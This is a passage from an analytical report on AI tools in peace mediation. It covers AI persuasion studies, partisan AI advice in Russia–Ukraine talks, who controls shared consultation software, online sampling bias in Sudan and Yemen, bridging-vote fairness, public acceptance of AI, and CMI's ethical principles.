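Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Although the debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Another experiment measured behaviour, which most persuasion studies do not. In it, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

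Part of the AI's advantage came from writing more, with an average of 294 words per reply compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, debaters who had received extra coaching matched it. A consultation platform could impose the same limits on every account, but not on a chatbot that contacts participants elsewhere.

These experiments dealt with British policy issues, and the participants were paid. The researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long political conversations with a chatbot outside a study. People who have lost relatives in a war may also be much harder to persuade. Mass persuasion by chatbot is a plausible risk in peace consultations, but nobody has yet observed it there.

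### Advice for one side

On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special envoy, told a conference in Moscow that AI helps him prepare for peace talks with Ukraine. According to the Ukrainian news report *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною* (РБК-Україна), he said that one can ask AI how to make an agreement better reflect Russia's position and address its concerns with stronger arguments. He did not name the model. The Russian newspaper report *Дмитриев* (Ведомости, 2026) also says he told the audience that AI helps prepare for international negotiations.

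This is partisan advice, like the advice lawyers and diplomats have always given their own side. Ukraine's negotiators can ask a chatbot the same question about their own concerns, and nobody in the talks has to believe that the answer is neutral. Dmitriev, a senior negotiator in a major war, says he uses AI this way, but his statement does not show that AI changed any clause or made a deal more or less likely. A clearer statement of Russia's concerns might help the other side address them. The more immediate danger is that users who paste a confidential draft into a commercial chatbot share it with the company that runs it.

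Unequal access could still affect the terms. In the bargaining example based on Fearon's theory, both sides prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 to a war. If A has a better AI adviser, it might get 58 instead of 50. B would be worse off but would still have no reason to fight. Peace would be at risk if B's delegates were persuaded by a stream of plausible arguments to accept less than 40. B's commanders would then have a reason to go back to war once they understood the terms. A could also overrate the advantage from its AI and demand more than B will accept.

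Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the 2026 study that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. In their 2025 study, a small open model that can run on a laptop was, after training for persuasion, at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which is more reassuring for poorer parties. Neither study involved bargaining, in which delegates have their own advisers, know that the other side wants something from them, and can refuse. A direct test would randomly give AI advice to both negotiators, one or neither, then compare the terms, the number of deals and how many deals the parties kept.

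A mediator can reduce the inequality by offering both sides the same assistant, with separate, confidential accounts. The offer is fair only if the assistant works equally well in both sides' languages, and each side has to trust that the mediator cannot read its questions.

### Control of the shared tool

Capture is more serious than partisan advice because one party, host or supplier controls a process that is presented as neutral. If Russia supplied the program that summarised both sides' proposals, Ukraine could not protect itself by using a better chatbot of its own. The harm comes from misplaced trust and may continue for months before anyone notices.

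A host government has the simplest means of control, because it can cut the network where the opposition is strong or block a service. Sudan's authorities blocked WhatsApp calls, though there is no sign that they were targeting the consultation there. Wählisch and Kufus warn that leaders can misuse dialogues to consolidate their power. A party that runs its own consultation can also choose which results to publish. The mediator can guard against this by agreeing on a publication date with all sides before voting starts, so that nobody can suppress an unwelcome result without breaking the agreement.

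Funders and suppliers usually have subtler influence. Wählisch and Kufus write that the UN's partnership with Remesh made dialogues much cheaper, but that such arrangements tie organisers to donors' priorities and to the company's licence terms. A funder that dislikes a result can also decline to renew a short-term grant. Wählisch and Kufus do not report any case of a funder or supplier altering a result. Open-source software such as Polis removes the need for a licence, but someone still has to pay for servers and for staff who can run it.

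The strongest protection against these risks is a count that no single organisation controls. The organisers could remove the demographic details and give the anonymous votes to two technical teams, one chosen by each side, which would run the ranking separately. If their results matched, neither side would have to trust the supplier's calculations. A recount cannot detect false accounts or loaded questions. Even votes without names can reveal someone with an unusual pattern of answers, so the teams would have to work on a secure computer and take away only the totals.

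## Consent, representation and authority

Even without manipulation, a consultation may not bind anyone. Leaders can sign an agreement, but people who had no part in it may refuse to disarm, give back land or let former enemies return. According to the United Nations, an agreement usually lasts if the parties are committed to it, the population accepts it, it addresses the causes of the conflict, and it can withstand the strains of implementation. AI tools might help most with the population's acceptance. But the people these tools reach online poorly represent the population, and the participants in Libya, Yemen and Sudan had no power to reject what the negotiators decided.

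### Consent, impartiality and ownership

Under UN guidance, the parties' consent can grow or shrink. A party may agree to discuss one issue, accept wider talks later, and withdraw if it splits into factions. If only some parties agree, the mediator has to judge whether that is enough to begin, which depends partly on whether the others could wreck the talks.

The guidance dates from 2012 and does not cover AI. A party that accepts a mediator has not agreed to let a language model read its private proposals. A careful mediator would ask for consent to each use separately, such as translation, summarising or drafting, and let a party refuse one without leaving the talks. Even then, a party that changes its mind can only stop future use, because the mediator will still remember any analysis of the party's weak points.

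The UN defines impartiality as treating the parties fairly and having no material interest in the outcome. Software can fall short of this even if nobody intends to be unfair. The Sudan chatbot Akord.ai, for instance, reflects its makers' preference for power-sharing. A human mediator may have the same preference, but the parties can argue with that person or ask for someone else. The UN also advises mediators to hand over to another mediator if they cannot stay balanced.

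Before they see any drafts, the parties could negotiate the voting rule that the Habermas Machine uses to combine people's rankings. They can't examine the language model that writes the drafts as easily, and Tessler and colleagues accept that this opacity can undermine the legitimacy of the result.

The UN also wants the parties and the wider society to feel that the process is theirs, and it advises mediators to let the parties take credit for what they agree. A commander will find it harder to persuade fighters to accept a concession if it came from a computer. It seems better for mediators to tell the parties that AI is producing options, then let them choose among the options and rewrite them. If mediators instead kept the AI drafts private and let the delegates write their own text, the parties would have no chance to refuse the use of the software.

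UN mediators should also encourage the parties to consult their own supporters, including the rank and file. None of the Libyan, Yemeni or Sudanese dialogues is known to have sought out fighters. Commanders might learn from an anonymous consultation inside their armed group which ceasefire terms their fighters would obey. They cannot learn this from a survey of civilians. Nobody seems to have tried such a consultation, and perhaps few commanders would allow it.

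### Who is missing online

The UN does not expect everyone affected by a war to take part directly in negotiations. It suggests opinion polls and social media as ways to widen participation, so a digital dialogue fits its idea of inclusivity. But war and poverty keep many of the people most affected offline.

At the end of 2020, about two thirds of people in urban Colombia had steady internet access, compared with less than a quarter in rural areas, according to figures cited by Wählisch and Kufus. Much of the country's long war took place in the countryside, so an online consultation would have missed many of the people who had lived through the worst of it.

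Internet access has grown unevenly since then. ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, estimates that 76% of the world's population now uses the internet. 王's *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, gives 93% for high-income countries and 32% for low-income ones. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, a compilation of internet statistics, puts Sudan's share at 28.7% at the end of 2025, more than two years into the war.

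The armies also decide who can connect. Access Now, a digital rights group, reports that both sides in Sudan have cut connections to tighten control of territory and probably to hide atrocities. One shutdown in February 2024 left almost 30 million people without internet or phone calls for several weeks, according to Clingendael's *Internet Lifeline Sudan*. People can therefore lose access to a consultation just when the fighting reaches them.

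Women are often harder to reach than men. In March 2025 UN Women surveyed 2,190 Afghans and found that 93% of men owned a phone of some kind, compared with 80% of urban women and 61% of rural women. The Feminist Internet Research Network's *Breaking barriers* (2023) reports that in parts of rural Sudan, men prevent women from having smartphones or going online because they believe the internet changes women's behaviour. It adds that many Sudanese women who are online use false names so that their families will not recognise them. Anonymity in a digital dialogue may help these women, but it does little for a woman who has to borrow her husband's phone and record a voice message while he listens.

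In Yemen, the gap between town and country matters less because few people in either have reliable internet access. *Advancing digital health in Yemen* cites a survey in which 95% of rural women and 88% of rural men could rarely or never use the internet, compared with 89% of women and 83% of men in towns.

Language barriers also exclude people, although this is improving. Wählisch and Kufus point to Saba, a model that the French company Mistral built for Arabic and other languages of the Middle East and South Asia, as a sign that organisers will no longer need to collect material for every dialect themselves. However, a better Arabic model is still of little use to Sudanese who are more comfortable in Fur or Beja.

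Where connections are poor, organisers can link villages several kilometres apart with long-distance Wi-Fi, or use a system called RedRose, which records answers offline and uploads them when a connection returns. Wählisch and Kufus also recommend combining online sessions with meetings in person. The meetings would reach more people but bring back much of the cost and danger of fieldwork that the software was meant to avoid.

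### Why thousands of volunteers are not a sample

A large number of participants does not make up for those who are missing. Suppose that 80% of Sudanese who are online support a proposal, but only 50% of those offline do. With 28.7% of the population online, national support is

0.287 × 80% + 0.713 × 50% ≈ 59%

An online consultation would report about 80%, which is 21 points too high. With 1,000 participants, chance would typically move the result by up to 2.5 points either way, and with 100,000 participants by only a quarter of a point. The 21-point error would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the share of people offline and on how much their views differ:

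error = share offline × (support online − support offline)

Organisers rarely know what people offline think. If 80% of people online support the proposal and nothing is known about the rest, national support could be anywhere from 23% to 94%. Even this range assumes that the participants, who volunteered, are typical of people online.

Weighting the answers can correct some imbalances. Women made up at most 15% of participants in the Libyan dialogues. With a 15% share, organisers could give women half the total weight by counting each woman's answer almost six times as heavily as each man's. But this corrects only women's share of the total, not which women took part. Those who did had a phone, a connection and enough safety to answer, and weighting gives their views more influence over what the organisers report about women who had none of these.

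A smaller survey that visits randomly chosen people at home can be much more informative than a larger one that relies on online volunteers. UN Women's Afghan survey went door to door under Taliban rule, so it could include people without phones. Such surveys are not possible everywhere, but this one shows that they can sometimes be done in a dangerous country.

A consultation does not always need a representative sample. If one farmer explains that a proposed ceasefire line would cut a village off from its well, the mediator has learned something useful even if the farmer is not typical. Consultations are much more reliable for collecting objections and ideas like this than for reporting what percentage of a nation wants something.

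### Being consulted and having a say

In October 2016 Colombian voters narrowly rejected the government's peace agreement with the FARC rebels. The two sides had to revise it, though Congress then approved the new version without a second referendum. The voters had a say because their answer changed what the leaders could do. By contrast, the Libyans who told the UN that they wanted elections in December 2021 had no way to make anyone hold them.

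The Centre for International Law's *Peace in the Age of AI* (2026), a report on its webinar with CMI, concludes that people's online contributions matter only if they can influence the outcome.

Critics make the more serious charge that digital dialogues can give decisions made elsewhere an appearance of public support. Leaders can do this even if they report the votes honestly. They settle the main points, ask the public about broad goals that nearly everyone shares, and then announce that thousands of people helped shape the result. Anyone who objects to the details then seems to be opposing the people. Wanni raised doubts of this kind about Sudan's Tagadom process. Wählisch and Kufus warn that such an exercise may also harm later ones, because people who see nothing come of their answers have little reason to take part again.

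Practitioners reply that without such consultations, the public usually has no voice in negotiations. Wählisch and Kufus hope that AI can even bring in people who might otherwise try to spoil a deal. Negotiators can learn from even a flawed consultation that their supporters are less hostile to a compromise than they had assumed.

This is a good reply to the claim that consultations are worthless, but it does not answer the charge of false backing. Holding a consultation lets negotiators claim public support that they could not claim if they had met in private. The reply is also weaker for ceasefires than for constitutions. The UN accepts that ceasefire talks may have to be more exclusive to move quickly or protect participants.

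Publishing the results helps outsiders compare what the public said with what the leaders did. In Libya, the UN published results from its dialogues, and the political forum set out its main decisions on a website. A mediator could go further by asking the parties, before anyone votes, to list the decisions that are still open and to promise a written answer to every proposal that wins, say, 60% support in each group. The parties could still refuse a proposal, but they would have to do so publicly and give a reason.

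How fair a process feels is a poor guide to how much influence people had. Every peace agreement leaves some people with less than they wanted, and political scientists call their willingness to accept the result "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to increase it in a study of 181 online workers. An AI interviewer talked to people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on issues such as the minimum wage. Some participants could then explore a chart of the interviewees, hear clips of them speaking, and learn what experiences lay behind their opinions. All participants saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had used the chart considered the decisions more legitimate than the others did and had more trust and understanding, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people who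 disagreed.

The participants found the process more legitimate, which could help people to live with a settlement they dislike. But they were judging decisions in an experiment, with no real wages or jobs at stake, and they gained no real power. A government could use the same chart to make people feel better about a decision it had already made.

### Common ground between unequal sides

Another objection applies even if everyone took part freely and honestly. If one side is much stronger, looking for statements that both sides accept can hide the injustice that divides them, such as the stronger side's army having taken the weaker side's farmland.

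| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both peoples deserve dignity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All attacks should stop | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| A should pay for the land | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| A should return the land | 10% | 95% | 10% |

The proposal to return the land ranks last, although hardly anyone in B opposes it. Both groups can block a statement by rejecting it, but deadlock helps A, which keeps the land as long as nothing changes. A rule that treats the groups alike therefore favours whichever side benefits from the status quo. Foreign governments that see only the top of the list may conclude that the two peoples mostly agree, and put less pressure on A.

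B's leaders can sign a ceasefire and keep demanding the land, because agreeing on one point does not cancel a claim on another. Organisers can also publish the statements that failed, with each side's votes, so that readers see the dispute as well as the agreement. But publishing each side's results separately can also increase division, which is why Konya and colleagues withheld theirs.

Common ground can address questions of justice. Most of the Israeli Jewish peacebuilders who voted in the 2024 process endorsed a call to end the occupation, though a random sample of Israeli Jews might well have ranked it near the bottom.

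Some questions should not depend on a vote. UN mediators must treat the parties fairly while upholding certain universal principles, so the UN distinguishes impartiality from neutrality. For example, they cannot endorse an amnesty for genocide or war crimes, even if it would score well in every group. Similarly, if B's farmers legally own the land, a low score does not change their ownership.

The objection is right that a bridging score does not measure justice, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop looking for common ground, because continued fighting often hurts the weaker side more. B's people may reasonably want the attacks to stop now and the argument over land to continue. That choice should be theirs, and organisers should tell them plainly that agreeing on a ceasefire may reduce the outside pressure for anything more.

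### Do people accept AI in the process?

Even a fair process may lose support if people don't want AI in it. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested this with 1,850 people who broadly matched the adult population of Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, from a list of twelve, involved in organising a public discussion. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to AI and three to people. After each description, participants rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good the discussion would be.

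Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. These effects are small (roughly d = 0.15 and d = 0.22). People particularly disliked AI for summarising contributions, organising arguments and combining opinions, the main functions of Remesh, Polis and the Habermas Machine. They were about as happy for AI to check facts as for humans to do it, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider AI less suited to that task.

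The penalty nearly disappeared among people who saw large benefits and few risks in AI, and was strongest among sceptics. If people who distrust AI stay away from a consultation, and also tend to distrust the government or foreign mediators, the results will overstate public trust.

The participants read about AI but did not use it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch contrast their result with the more favourable reactions of people who had tried the Habermas Machine, and suggest that experience may make people more supportive. But people have to decide whether to join before they have that experience.

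How much AI decides also affects its legitimacy. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an earlier German experiment on decisions by public authorities. People considered AI less legitimate than human officials overall. They found it more acceptable when it supported officials than when it replaced them, and consistently rejected decisions made by AI alone. This favours tools that leave the decision to negotiators, as nearly all existing tools do.

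All of this comes from a country at peace. No published survey appears to have asked people in a war zone whether they would trust an agreement less if AI had helped produce it. The worries about trust that Atalan and colleagues recorded came from mediators and technology experts.

Resistance to AI mediation tools could be stronger or weaker in a war. Wählisch and Kufus cite research on Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where communities traditionally settle disputes face to face and may see a digital platform as a foreign imposition. But they also cite a study in which people who used chatbots for their mental health valued a patient listener that did not judge them. Someone who distrusts every human official might value the same qualities in a chatbot used for a peace consultation.

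Researchers could test at little cost whether a language model's involvement affects people's willingness to accept an agreement. They could show people in a conflict zone the same draft, tell a random half that a language model helped write it, and compare acceptance rates between the two halves. Without this test, a mediator may not learn how people feel about the use of AI until a politician who opposes the agreement tells the public that a machine wrote it.

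### Written rules and who enforces them

Practitioners have begun to write rules for themselves. Dialogue Action called ethical frameworks an urgent priority in 2025. CMI's *AI in peacebuilding and mediation* (2025) describes a workshop on a code of conduct that CMI and two partners held in Geneva that October, and reports plans for a detailed guide and a free course on responsible use. In March 2026, CMI launched its own ten principles, which drew partly on similar discussions (CMI 2026).

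CMI's *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* commits the organisation to using AI only where it demonstrably adds value to work led by people. AI may support decisions but not make them, and staff should treat its output as one source among many and never as neutral. CMI also promises to avoid AI where something simpler would do and stop using it if it no longer serves peace.

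Informed consent is among the most demanding commitments. CMI says people should understand how a tool works, what its limits are and what happens to their data. In CMI's Yemeni consultation, that would mean explaining to someone with a basic education what two AI programs would do with their voice message. If the explanation is too long, people may agree without reading it.

The principles apply only to CMI, and they provide for no outside monitoring, complaints procedure or penalty. The UN's guidance on mediation is also only advisory. At the May 2026 webinar, speakers called for several of the missing safeguards, including audit trails (records of what the software did and who approved it), rules for buying software, and a way for people to challenge errors that affect them. Wählisch also warned that having a "human in the loop" can give false reassurance if that person merely approves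 results they cannot question. A mediator who reads no Arabic and approves an AI summary of 900 Arabic comments would satisfy a rule requiring human oversight, but could not check the summary against the comments.

Some organisations could enforce such rules without a new law. Donors could make funding for a consultation conditional on its organisers keeping an audit trail and appointing someone independent to hear complaints. The warring parties can already withdraw their consent and leave the talks, which is a powerful sanction, but ordinary participants have no comparable power. If the software mistranslated an answer from a woman in Darfur, she would first have to find out, and even then nobody would have a duty to correct it.
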